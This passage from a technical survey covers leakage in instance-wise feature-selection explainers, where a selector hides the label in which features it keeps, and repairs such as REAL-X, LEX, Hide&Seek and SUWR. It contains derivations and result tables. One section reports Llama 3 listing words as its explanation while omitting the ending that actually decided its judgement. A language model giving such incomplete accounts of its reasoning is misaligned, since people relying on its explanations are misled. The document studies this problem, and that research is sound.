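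The mask alone determines the label here. A reader who trusts the first explanation would wrongly conclude that $x_1 = 1$ is enough for a label of 2. Unless the selector encodes the label in its mask, a predictor needs both features every time to avoid errors.

### What counts as leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues define *label leakage* as a case where knowing which features the selector kept changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows the kept values. *Feature leakage* is the same problem for the values of the dropped features. Let $M$ be the selector's mask. A selector avoids both if, for every instance and every subset $S$ it might keep,

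$$p(y \mid x_S, M = S) = p(y \mid x_S) \quad \text{and} \quad p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S, M = S) = p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$$

The first row of the table violates both equations. If $x_1 = 1$, the label is 2 with probability ½, but the probability becomes 1 once we know that the selector kept only $x_1$. The probability that $x_2 = 1$ changes in the same way.

From these definitions, Oosterhuis and colleagues derive a condition on the selector itself. The probability of a mask may depend only on the values that the mask keeps:

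$$p(M = S \mid x) = p(M = S \mid x_S)$$

The label must not affect this probability either, if the selector has access to it. The argument for the dropped features is a single application of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S, M = S)}{p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)} = \frac{p(M = S \mid x)}{p(M = S \mid x_S)}$$

There is no feature leakage when the left side equals 1. The right side equals 1 exactly when the condition holds. To prove that a selector leaks, we only need two instances that agree on the kept values but give the mask different probabilities. The instances (1, 1) and (1, 0) agree on $x_1$, but the selector keeps $x_1$ alone for the first and not for the second.

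The condition is strict. Suppose a selector must keep exactly one feature, and every combination of feature values can occur. Under the condition, changing $x_1$ can't affect the probability of any mask that drops $x_1$. The mask probabilities add up to 1, so the change can't affect the probability of keeping $x_1$ either. The same is true of every other feature, so the selector must choose with the same probabilities for every instance, which defeats the purpose of instance-wise selection.

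Even the ideal rules behind L2X and INVASE can violate the condition, because they use the whole instance to find its best subset. In the flu example, INVASE's ideal rule can show "fever: yes" only when the patient also has chills, so the shown fever reveals the dropped symptom. Leakage can therefore come from the rules themselves as well as from training, and joint training rewards the predictor for exploiting it.

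### How much one kept feature can encode

Jethani and colleagues prove two lemmas about selectors trained jointly with their predictors. In the first, the labels are an exact function of the features. If there are at least as many features as classes, and the objective penalizes selecting more features, the best possible selector keeps at most one feature per instance.

In the code that the proof constructs, the selector determines the class from the full instance and keeps one feature that stands for that class, such as the first pixel for the digit 0 and the second for the digit 1. The predictor infers the class from the pixel's position and ignores its value. This gives perfect accuracy with one feature, so selecting more would only increase the penalty.

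*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a medical example. An explainer keeps the patient's height if the full record points to pneumonia, and hair colour if it points to a common cold. Neither feature is related to pneumonia, but the choice between them predicts the diagnosis as well as the full record does.

A similar code works when the label is uncertain and the selector has to pass on a probability. Jethani and colleagues count the available masks. With $D$ features and at most $J$ of them kept, the number is

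$$\sum_{i=0}^{J} \binom{D}{i}$$

and each mask can stand for a different set of class probabilities. A handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there are 785 masks with at most one pixel. For a task with two classes, that is enough to transmit a probability in steps of 0.13 percentage points. Allowing two pixels raises the number of masks to 307,721. The roughly $10^{17}$ ten-word subsets of an average IMDB review could carry about 56 bits, while "positive" or "negative" takes only one.

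### Why switch features disappear

The other lemma concerns labels that come from a decision tree. Switch features, such as $X_{11}$ in Syn4 to Syn6, decide which branch to follow, and each branch ends in a formula that uses its own distinct set of features. The lemma is that the best selector under a size penalty drops the switch features.

In Syn4, the label depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$ if $X_{11}$ is negative, and on $X_3$ to $X_6$ otherwise. One selector could keep $X_{11}$ and the features in the formula that applies, and another could keep only the features in the formula. The second selector's predictor is just as accurate, because $X_{11}$ is negative whenever it receives $X_1$ and $X_2$. The second selector is penalized for one fewer feature, so the first can't be optimal.

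L2X has no size penalty, so its objective favors dropping the switch only when the budget is tight. Otherwise, the objective favors neither rule.

Jethani and colleagues illustrate this problem with a hospital patient who has chest pain. If the patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could keep the relevant image and omit troponin, so the doctor would not learn why that image mattered.

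### Checking a mask with a separate predictor

A high accuracy from the jointly trained predictor can't show whether the selector found useful features or a useful code. Training a fresh predictor on the same selector's masks doesn't help, because it can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues therefore introduced EVAL-X, a predictor that trains on random masks, like FastSHAP's surrogate. Each mask $r$ keeps every feature with probability ½, whatever the instance, and the predictor $q$ learns to maximise

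$$\mathbb{E}_{x, y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q(y \mid x_r, r)\big]$$

These masks don't encode the label, so the predictor's best output for any of them is $p(y \mid x_r)$, the probability of the label given the kept values. After training, EVAL-X receives the features the selector chose, and its accuracy measures how well their values predict the label.

In the two-bit example, an ideal EVAL-X would have to guess between two labels in each of the first three rows, and in the last row it would wrongly answer 1. It would be right 37.5% of the time on average, compared with 100% for the jointly trained predictor. A predictor that saw no features and always answered 1 would be right half the time.

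A trained EVAL-X only approximates these probabilities. To check the approximation, Jethani and colleagues trained 2,048 separate networks on each synthetic data set, one for every subset of the 11 features. EVAL-X gave lower AUROCs than the separate networks, by at most 0.027. This difference reversed the order of L2X and INVASE on one data set, where the two were nearly tied.

### What EVAL-X found

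Jethani and colleagues applied EVAL-X to L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. They built BASE-X as a control, a jointly trained selector similar to INVASE but with a less noisy gradient estimate. They tested all three on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. The table shows the accuracy of each method's own predictor and of EVAL-X on the same masks.

| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
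|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |
| No selection | 97.8% | – | 78.0% | – |

L2X kept one pixel per image. With that pixel, EVAL-X did no better than by always guessing the most common digit, which makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test set. L2X kept so few pixels partly because of how Jethani and colleagues tuned the methods. For each method, they chose the setting that kept the fewest features while the method's own predictor stayed within five points of the accuracy with all features. This rule favours settings that encode the answer well in the choice of features, and L2X with 50 or 100 pixels might have given better explanations.

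The result for L2X doesn't depend on whether EVAL-X is accurate, because no single pixel can distinguish ten digits 96% of the time. The results for INVASE and BASE-X are less certain, because EVAL-X has to extrapolate when it receives far fewer pixels than it was trained on. A random training mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 340.

BASE-X shows clear signs of using a code, since it marked the digits 1 and 7 by keeping few pixels or none. But INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, and a mask that hardly varies can't carry much information. Some of INVASE's fall to 50.3% may therefore reflect errors in EVAL-X.

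About half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so all three methods' selections did little better than chance under EVAL-X. Doctors diagnose the condition from the width of the heart relative to the chest, so a good explanation should include the edges of both, but the selections left out many of these areas. Two radiologists compared the selections on 50 X-rays and, on average, ranked all three methods below REAL-X, a selector designed to prevent encoding.

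The synthetic tests used close variants of Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, in which the switch feature matters for every instance. The jointly trained selectors kept it in 24% to 62% of cases:

| Data set | L2X | INVASE | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant of Syn4 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 35.0% |
| Variant of Syn5 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 24.5% |
| Variant of Syn6 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 27.2% |

In theory, an optimal selector with a size penalty would never keep the switch. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's figures to incomplete training. L2X's highest figure comes from the variant of Syn6, where it had a budget of five features but each formula uses only four, which left one place free for the switch.

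Training can also lead a selector away from this optimum, as Sun and Wang's gradual penalty did for INVASE on Syn5. In such cases, optimising the same objective more fully could make the explanations worse.

Omitting the switch had a modest effect on the scores. The largest drop was in INVASE's AUROC on the first data set, from 0.803 with its own predictor to 0.740 under EVAL-X. The selectors still kept most of the other relevant features, so the code only had to indicate to the predictor which formula applied.

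### Codes that EVAL-X can miss

Puli and colleagues say that an explanation encodes when the choice of mask carries information about the label beyond what the kept values provide, which is the same test used for label leakage in the two-bit example. They prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But reaching that score may take more features than the user allows, and under such a limit EVAL-X can score an explanation that encodes above one that doesn't.

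The example has three independent fair coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label copies $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$, but is flipped 10% of the time. The table gives the average loss in bits (lower is better), calculated for ideal predictors.

| What the explainer keeps | Features kept | Loss, jointly trained predictor | Loss, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$, and whichever of $a$ and $b$ it points to | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
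| Only the one that $c$ points to | 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Always $a$ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Always $c$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row encodes $c$ in its choice between $a$ and $b$. Unlike the jointly trained predictor, EVAL-X can distinguish this row from the first. But if the user allows only one feature, the second row has the lowest loss under EVAL-X too. EVAL-X removes the benefit of the code, but the explanation still scores well because it picks the more informative of $a$ and $b$.

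A selector can also encode its prediction in a word that is itself predictive of the label. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a selector can use "not great" to classify the review as negative and then highlight "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review in general. EVAL-X would also predict "negative" from "terrible", even though the word describes the reviewer's day. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that explanations built purely to encode a prediction can score well under EVAL-X.

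Puli and colleagues propose measuring the code as the mutual information between the label and the mask, given the kept values. Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a multiple of this quantity from the EVAL-X score. If the multiple is large enough and the estimates are accurate, any explanation that encodes information about the label in its choice of mask scores lower than any that doesn't.

They used STRIPE-X on explanations by the language model Llama 3, which was not trained jointly with a predictor. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and ended with either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". The prompt told Llama 3 to list every word it had used to judge the film. For a review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" film, it listed only "hollow" with the first ending and only "resplendent" with the second. In more than 70% of cases,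 it picked the right adjective but omitted the ending, which determines which adjective applies to the film.

### How graded scores can leak

Jethani and colleagues point out that a network that produces graded scores can also encode the answer in them. Suppose it gives each feature a weight, and training only requires the weighted sum to reproduce the output. For an output of 0.98, it could give a weight of 0.49 to an irrelevant feature with a value of 2, and zero to everything else. FastSHAP's training makes this difficult because the scores for each instance have to fit the outputs for many random subsets of features.

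Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a different leak, which can occur without a trained explainer. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and most other graded methods are *class-dependent*, meaning they produce separate scores for each class. If a researcher asks for the scores of the true label, features that count against that label get low scores. Showing only the top features then hides the evidence against the label. In their example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the chance of readmission based on the full note is 55%. Leaving out "denies" could raise the apparent chance to 80%.

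A selector that hides the answer in its choice of features can make a few features seem more informative than all of them together. In the proof, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is always ½, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The selector shows $x_1$ if $x_1$ supports the true label, and otherwise shows the uninformative $x_2$.

At $x_1 = 0.2$, the label is 1 with probability 0.35. If the label is 0, the reader receives $x_1$ and assigns the true label a probability of 0.65. If the label is 1, the reader receives $x_2$ and assigns the true label a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.35. The average loss is 0.75 bits with one feature, compared with 0.93 bits with both.

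An explainer that doesn't use the true label can't make that label look too likely on average, because no calculation on the features can add information about the label. One solution is therefore to explain the class that the network predicts. But the top features can still make that class look too likely for particular instances.

Another example from the paper has three classes and two binary features. Class 1 has probability 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and ½ otherwise, with the other two classes sharing the rest equally. The features are independent, with $x_1 = 1$ for 80% of instances and $x_2 = 1$ for half. The model always predicts class 1, with probability 0.5 at (0, 0). The table shows two kinds of Shapley values for this instance, calculated here with conditional removal.

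| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Probability of class 1 from the top feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for class 1 | −0.30 | +0.10 | 0.90 |
| SHAP-KL | +0.43 | −0.31 | 0.50 |

The ordinary Shapley values rank $x_2$ first because it raises the probability of class 1. A reader who sees only $x_2 = 0$ would put that probability at 0.9, but the actual probability is 0.5. The average output of 0.7 plus the two scores gives exactly 0.5, so the complete list isn't misleading. The leak appears when someone turns the scores into a mask by cutting off the ranking.

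SHAP-KL is the alternative that Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath propose. It calculates Shapley values for a different quantity, the closeness of the output on a subset to the full output:

$$u(S) = -\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x_S)\big)$$

A surrogate trained on random masks estimates both distributions. At (0, 0), knowing $x_1 = 0$ fixes the class probabilities, so $x_1$ ranks first and the reader reaches the right answer. The disadvantage is that the sign of a SHAP-KL score no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers the probability of a class. A positive score means that the feature brings the prediction closer to the full output. The method therefore loses one of the main advantages of graded scores over masks.

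### Three clinical data sets

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath tested for this leak on three tasks: detecting a heart conduction disorder from electrocardiograms, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and using hospital discharge notes to predict readmission within 30 days. For each method, they kept a growing share of the highest-scoring features and estimated the probability of the true label with a surrogate model trained on randomly masked inputs, as in EVAL-X.

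When the scores were for the true label, many of the seven class-dependent methods did better with some of the features than the surrogate did with all of them. This happened on all three data sets. SHAP-KL and its amortized version, FastSHAP-KL, generally did no better than the surrogate with all features.

FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photographs and SHAP-KL on the discharge notes were small exceptions. Neither method uses the true label, so their excess must come from errors in the surrogate. The class-dependent methods had a larger excess, which suggests that leakage caused most of it.

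The researchers then gave the class-dependent methods the predicted class instead. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the true label as the share of kept features rises from 0 to 100%. Values closer to zero are better. SHAP-S is SHAP with the same surrogate as SHAP-KL, so each pair differs mainly in what the Shapley values measure.

| Method | Electrocardiograms | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
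|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |

The KL versions did better on the electrocardiograms and the photographs, though SHAP-KL's lead on the photographs is within the margin of error. They did slightly worse on the notes. The measure favors SHAP-KL because both score subsets by how well they preserve the whole output. It doesn't test whether the scores help someone who wants to know what raises the probability of one class.

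Class-dependent scores remain suitable for finding which features make a particular class more likely. A chemist looking for antibiotics, for example, may want to know which parts of each molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing. The chemist would compute scores for that same class on every molecule, so the choice of class can't reveal the true label.

### Telling the two leaks apart

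In encoding, the selector's choice of features reveals information from the features it dropped. The leak in class-dependent scores comes from giving the explainer the true label. Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition of label leakage covers both problems, but they need different checks.

Comparing accuracy on the selected features with accuracy on all the features can expose an explainer that has access to the label, because its top features may predict the label better than the full instance does. The comparison can't expose encoding, because a selector that receives only the features can at best match the accuracy of the full instance, and a perfect code matches it, as in the two-bit example.

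By contrast, a predictor trained on random masks can expose encoding because it never learned the code, but it doesn't correct for one-sided evidence. The values an explainer picks to support the true label are real, and they raise that label's probability under any predictor. In the clinical tests, which used such a predictor, the class-dependent methods still did better with some of the features than with all of them.

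## Repairs that stop the selector from passing a code

Encoding needs a selector that reads the whole instance and a predictor that learns what the selector's choice of features means. To prevent this, REAL-X changes how the predictor trains, LEX and Hide&Seek disguise the missing features, and SUWR limits what the selector can read.

### REAL-X: separate training for the predictor

Jethani and colleagues introduced REAL-X together with EVAL-X, the separate predictor they use to check masks. REAL-X trains two networks on different objectives. The predictor $q$ has the same objective as EVAL-X and learns to predict the label from randomly masked instances. The selector $\pi$ looks for masks $m$ that help this predictor, at a price of $\lambda$ per kept feature:

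$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \pi(x)}\big[\log q(y \mid x_m, m) - \lambda |m|\big]$$

The selector's objective is essentially the same as INVASE's, but the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it can't learn to decode them. Each training step draws both kinds of mask for a batch of instances and updates both networks. Fully training the predictor before the selector works about as well.

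This rewards the selector for keeping switch features. In the example with three coin tosses, where $c$ decides whether the label copies $a$ or $b$, a jointly trained predictor does just as well when the selector drops $c$. REAL-X's predictor is trained on random masks, where the label often copies $b$ even when only $a$ is shown, so dropping $c$ raises its loss from 0.47 to 0.64 bits. The best selector therefore keeps $c$ if the penalty per feature is below 0.17 bits.

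Like INVASE, REAL-X draws masks of exact zeros and ones and can't differentiate through the draw. It uses the score-function gradient, but makes it less noisy with a technique called REBAR. Let $h(m)$ be the predictor's log-probability for the label, $z$ a smoothed mask that rounds to $m$, and $\tilde z$ a second smoothed mask drawn from those that also round to $m$. The gradient estimate for $h$ is

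$$\big[h(m) - h(\tilde z)\big]\,\nabla \log \pi(m \mid x) - \nabla h(\tilde z) + \nabla h(z)$$

Since $h(\tilde z)$ is usually close to $h(m)$, the bracket is small and varies little from draw to draw. The last two terms correct for the subtraction, so the estimate stays unbiased, unlike L2X's.

REBAR doesn't prevent encoding. BASE-X, the control method from the previous section, uses the same gradient but trains its predictor on the selector's masks. It kept the switch feature in at most 35% of cases, while REAL-X kept it every time. The table compares the two on the close variants of Syn4 to Syn6.

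| Data set | REAL-X, TPR / FDR | BASE-X, TPR / FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Variant of Syn4 | 98.4% / 10.7% | 84.7% / 1.3% |
| Variant of Syn5 | 96.7% / 6.3% | 75.6% / 1.6% |
| Variant of Syn6 | 93.5% / 2.6% | 83.5% / 1.1% |

REAL-X finds more of the relevant features but also keeps more irrelevant ones. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to its predictor's harder task of predicting from random subsets of features. Ellinson and colleagues add that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features, and that a predictor trained on half the features may predict poorly from only a few.

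On handwritten digits, REAL-X's own predictor was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for EVAL-X on the same masks. The best of the jointly trained methods reached only 56.9% under EVAL-X. This comparison favours REAL-X somewhat, because its predictor and EVAL-X train on the same objective. If both had learned that objective perfectly, they would agree on every mask, so the seven-point gap suggests that the selector found some masks on which its own predictor's errors happened to help.

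Two radiologists ranked explanations of 50 chest X-rays, with 1 as the best rank. REAL-X had a mean rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. The radiologists judged whether the visible areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, so the ranking shows that REAL-X's selections made medical sense, but not which areas a trained network relied on.

### LEX: filling the gaps with plausible values

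*Explainability as statistical inference* places L2X, INVASE and REAL-X in a single statistical model called LEX, short for "latent variable as explanation". The mask is the latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to produce the label. LEX draws a mask, replaces the dropped features, and predicts the label from the completed instance $\tilde x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p(\tilde x \mid x_m)}\big[g_y(\tilde x)\big]$$

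Training maximises the logarithm of this probability for the observed labels, usually with a penalty or a limit on the number of kept features. The three older methods put the logarithm inside the averages. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so each method maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of some version of LEX. The versions differ in how they draw masks and train the predictor, but all three replace dropped features with zeros.

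LEX instead replaces the dropped values with random draws from an imputer, a separate model of the data that generates values to fit the kept ones. For small images, the imputer can be a mixture of typical image patterns. It finds the patterns that best match the kept pixels, picks one with probability proportional to how well it matches, and draws the missing pixels from it. The predictor receives a complete image in which the replaced pixels aren't marked, so the selector can't use a pattern of blanks as a code.

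The paper also argues that replacing dropped features with zeros causes problems for REAL-X, even though its predictor trains separately. When the replacement is a constant, the ideal predictor has to jump between rules as the pattern of constants changes, and neural networks approximate such jumps poorly. Jethani and colleagues recommended a constant outside the feature's normal range but used zero in their experiments. On the artificial data, the LEX researchers found that performance fell sharply for constants outside −1 to 1, with or without separate training.

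A test for encoding in images placed a handwritten digit and a picture of a garment side by side in random order. The label was the digit, so any pixel selected from the garment was a mistake. When the selector kept about 10% of the pixels, LEX with random draws selected fewer garment pixels than the versions that used zeros, including the one modelled on REAL-X. It still classified the digits about as accurately as a network that saw the whole image. With separate training and a constant of −1, the selector chose pixels that formed the shape of the digit in both halves of the image, apparently because this helped the predictor.

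Random draws made no clear difference when the task was to recognise smiles in photographs of faces, where the correct features were those around the mouth. This may be because the predictor could not learn a code, since the researchers trained it on complete photographs and then fixed it, both for random draws and for constants without a surrogate. Replacing missing pixels with those of another random photograph worked about as well as using a generative network designed to complete faces.

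LEX can also use the explained network as the predictor and train only the selector. This removes the second network that could learn a code, and training then includes the explained network's responses to altered inputs. The paper describes this option, but its experiments train on true labels. The paper does not prove that LEX prevents encoding, and the results depend on how well the imputer models the data.

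### Hide&Seek: mixing features with random draws

Hide&Seek, published by Ellinson and colleagues in 2026, also disguises missing features but avoids the need for a complex imputer. Its selector, called Hide, gives each feature a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. The method then mixes the feature with a value $\hat x_i$ drawn from its marginal distribution:

$$z_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\hat x_i$$

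To get the random values, it shuffles each column of the training data separately. The predictor, called Seek, receives only $z$ and not the mask. Both networks train together to minimise

$$-\log g_y(z) + \frac{\lambda_t}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \Big(\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

where $t$ is the current pass through the data and $T$ the total number of passes. Every step is smooth, so ordinary gradients are enough. The price starts near zero and grows quadratically, which lets the networks learn to predict before they have to save on features. When Ellinson and colleagues made it grow linearly instead, the average TPR on the six artificial data sets fell from 97.7% to 78.4%.

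The most recent of these repairs trains with graded masks and only drops features after training, when it keeps those with mask values above 0.5. Unlike INVASE's loss, its loss isn't linear in the mask values, so the best value for a feature can lie between 0 and 1. Ellinson and colleagues use the average mask values to rank genes in breast cancer data. Mask values are not attributions, since they have no sign and don't add up to the output.

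#### How often a switch can disappear

Ellinson and colleagues also prove a new result about how often encoding can make the selector miss a relevant feature. Suppose the label depends on a feature only through the range it falls in, such as whether $X_{11}$ is positive or negative. The selector can drop the feature whenever it falls in one particular range, and the predictor can learn that a missing value means that range. Predictions stay equally good and the explanation is shorter, so this code scores better on the penalised objective than the correct masks do. The selector can therefore miss the feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range.

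For $X_{11}$ in Syn4 to Syn6, that is half the time. Jethani and colleagues' lemma on decision trees implies something stronger for these data, that the best selector drops the switch every time. But the new result also covers cases where no other feature reveals the range. If a shop sells ice cream only at 25 °C or above, a selector can drop the temperature on every warm day and the predictor can still predict that the shop made sales.

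Neither result shows what training will find. In 20 runs on each data set, INVASE kept the switch feature in a median of about 51% of instances and L2X in about 58%, close to what the code for one range would produce. When Ellinson and colleagues corrected this one error by hand, INVASE's TPR rose to at least 99.8% on all three data sets. In separate single runs with slightly correlated features, INVASE kept the switch only 5.9% of the time, closer to the lemma's prediction.

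Hide&Seek and REAL-X both kept the switch, $X_{11}$, a median of 100% of the time. If Hide drops $X_{11}$, Seek receives an ordinary value that has the wrong sign half the time. Nothing marks the value as a replacement, so Seek often applies the wrong formula, and dropping the switch no longer gives Hide an advantage. Hide&Seek still kept the switch at least 99.4% of the time when all the features had pairwise correlations of up to 0.9.

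#### What the guarantee requires

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the predictor's inputs have the same distribution as real instances, because the predictor then can't recognise replaced values. Hide&Seek as used doesn't meet this condition.

- Marginal draws ignore correlations. If two columns are copies of each other, a mismatch shows that one value is a replacement. Conditional draws would always match.
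- Partial mixing changes the spread of a feature. An equal mix of two independent standard normal values has a variance of ½ instead of 1, so values close to the average hint that the feature is partly masked. A mask of zeros and ones avoids this.

The guarantee applies to an idealised version with conditional draws and binary masks. Even for that version, the proof assumes the kept subset is fixed, whereas a selector chooses it based on the instance. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a variant that uses *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations, but it also affects the main argument.

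For example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair coin tosses, and let the label equal $a$. The selector always drops $a$ and keeps $b$ only when $b = a$. Replacement values come from the conditional distribution, and the completed instances have exactly the same distribution as real ones. But the value of $b$ that reaches the predictor equals the label every time the selector keeps $b$ and half the time otherwise, or 75% of the time overall, so the predictor can beat chance with an irrelevant feature.

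Keeping $a$ makes the predictor right every time, so for any penalty per feature, either keeping $a$ or keeping nothing gives a lower total loss than this code. Random draws still allow encoding, but they can remove much of its advantage, which fits the results for the switch feature.

### What a selector can do without a code

REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but its selector still uses every feature to choose which ones to drop. In the flu example, with a penalty of 0.1 bits per feature, REAL-X's ideal selector shows one symptom if the patient has both or neither, and no symptoms otherwise. Whether the patient has fever, when shown, therefore still reveals whether they have chills. The predictor doesn't use this information and gives 0.82 for "fever: yes".

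The selector has also picked the cases in which a guess from partial information happens to be good. The predictor's output differs from the full output by only 0.03 bits on average, with an average of 0.8 features kept per patient. If the masks could depend only on the values they keep, the average gap with 0.8 features would be at least 0.17 bits.

Oosterhuis and colleagues used such a limit to test existing methods. Their data had ten independent yes-or-no features, and the label was

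$$y = (x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8 + x_9x_{10})^2$$

Instance-wise selection is useful here because $x_2$ matters only if $x_1 = 1$. There are only 1,024 possible instances, so the researchers could use linear programming to compute the lowest error that any selector without leakage could reach for a given average number of features. The program had one unknown probability for each possible set of kept values, so two instances that agreed on the kept values had to share the same probability of receiving that mask.

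L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tabular data that selects features in several steps, all achieved errors below this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly with two features on average, although the label depends on all ten. Every method was trained and tested on all 1,024 instances, so the low errors can't be due to a lucky test sample. The masks must have depended on the values of dropped features.

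Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid information leakage, but they use the term differently from Oosterhuis and colleagues. For Ellinson and colleagues, leakage means that a predictor can learn to read the pattern of missing features, which REAL-X's predictor can't do. Oosterhuis and colleagues also count it as leakage if the choice of features reveals anything beyond the values shown, which can happen in REAL-X.

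### SUWR: choosing features without looking ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, keeps the selector from reading a feature until it has committed to showing it. The name stands for "sequential unmasking without reversion". For each instance, SUWR starts with an empty mask and repeats the following steps, up to a limit of $T$ rounds:

1. The selector reads the features revealed so far and computes a probability of stopping.
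2. If a random draw says stop, the predictor makes its prediction from the revealed features, and these are the explanation.
3. Otherwise the selector chooses one or more new features, again using only the revealed ones, and adds them to the mask.

SUWR never removes a feature once it is in the mask. To train the networks, Oosterhuis and colleagues draw a full sequence of $T$ selections, ignoring the decisions to stop. They weight the loss after each round by the probability that the process would have stopped there. As in INVASE, they use the score-function gradient to account for the random choice of features.

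SUWR provably doesn't leak. Its first choice depends on no feature values, and each later choice depends only on the values of features already in the mask. Since features never leave the mask, the final explanation includes every value that influenced a decision. The probability of any path to a mask therefore depends only on the values that the mask keeps, and so does the mask's total probability, summed over all such paths. This is the condition for having neither label leakage nor feature leakage. The proof holds for any selector and predictor, however badly trained.

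#### The price of not looking ahead

SUWR chooses the first feature before seeing any of an instance's values, so the probabilities for that choice are the same for every instance. In the flu example, this means it can't identify the patients with only one symptom and then give them an empty list. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per feature, its best policy is to show both symptoms for everyone, for a total loss of 0.20 bits per patient. REAL-X's ideal selector has a total loss of only 0.11 bits per patient, but it leaks.

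This drawback comes mostly from the ban on leakage itself. Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leakage-free selector if all combinations of feature values can occur. They give a partial argument but no proof.

When some combinations of feature values are impossible, SUWR can select more features than necessary. Suppose exactly one of three features is 1, with equal probability, and the label depends on which one. Showing only the feature that equals 1 leaks nothing, because its value implies that the others are 0. SUWR can't do this because it must keep every zero it reveals while searching. Its best policy needs $\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times 2 = 1.67$ features on average.

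SUWR can also be slow, because it runs the selector once per round. Oosterhuis and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds for images. Revealing several features at once, such as a patch of nine pixels, reduces the number of rounds but makes the explanation coarser.

#### Results on artificial data and images

On the ten-feature problem, SUWR came close to the limit for selectors without leakage and stayed on the permitted side. The researchers also ran the six standard data sets with separate training and test instances. Their results for Syn4 show the trade-offs:

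| Method | Switch feature kept | TPR | FDR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| INVASE | 56.0% | 91.0% | 10.2% | 0.792 |
| L2X | 56.5% | 79.2% | 34.7% | 0.781 |
| Relevant features only | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.818 |
| All features | 100% | 100% | 64% | 0.558 |

Banning leakage didn't reduce SUWR's accuracy here. SUWR predicted better than every other selection method on Syn4 and matched or beat them on the other five data sets. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that with leakage there are many more ways to overfit the training data, which would explain why methods that beat the limit on known instances did worse on new ones.

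SUWR's selections are less sparse than INVASE's. A method that always kept five features and found all the relevant ones would have an FDR of 20% on Syn4, because half of the instances have only three relevant features. SUWR could reveal one feature per round for up to five rounds, so it probably rarely stopped early. It still learned a sensible order on Syn6, where it consistently revealed the switch feature first.

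REAL-X kept far more irrelevant features than in Jethani and colleagues' test, where its false discovery rate was 10.7% on almost the same data with the same penalty weight. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the details of training.

SUWR also classified handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing more accurately than REAL-X with the same number of features. It needed fewer features than CAE, which selects the same pixels for every image. On the clothing pictures, SUWR with six patches was more accurate than CAE with ten. On the digits, SUWR and CAE were almost equally accurate once they kept more than 30 pixels.

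The order in which the selector chooses patches is itself an explanation. For one image of a 3, the first three patches ruled out every digit except 3 and 8. The fourth patch was blank, which pointed to a 3. When the researchers filled that patch with grey pixels, the prediction changed to 8. A mask would have highlighted all the patches alike, and SHAP's scores would not have shown that the last patch decided between 3 and 8.

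### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What prevents a code | What is proved | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | The predictor trains on random masks | An ideal predictor learns the label's probability given the kept values | The selector can use dropped values and exploit the predictor's errors |
| LEX | Random draws replace dropped features | Nothing about leakage | The selector can use dropped values, and a poor imputer can reveal which values are replacements |
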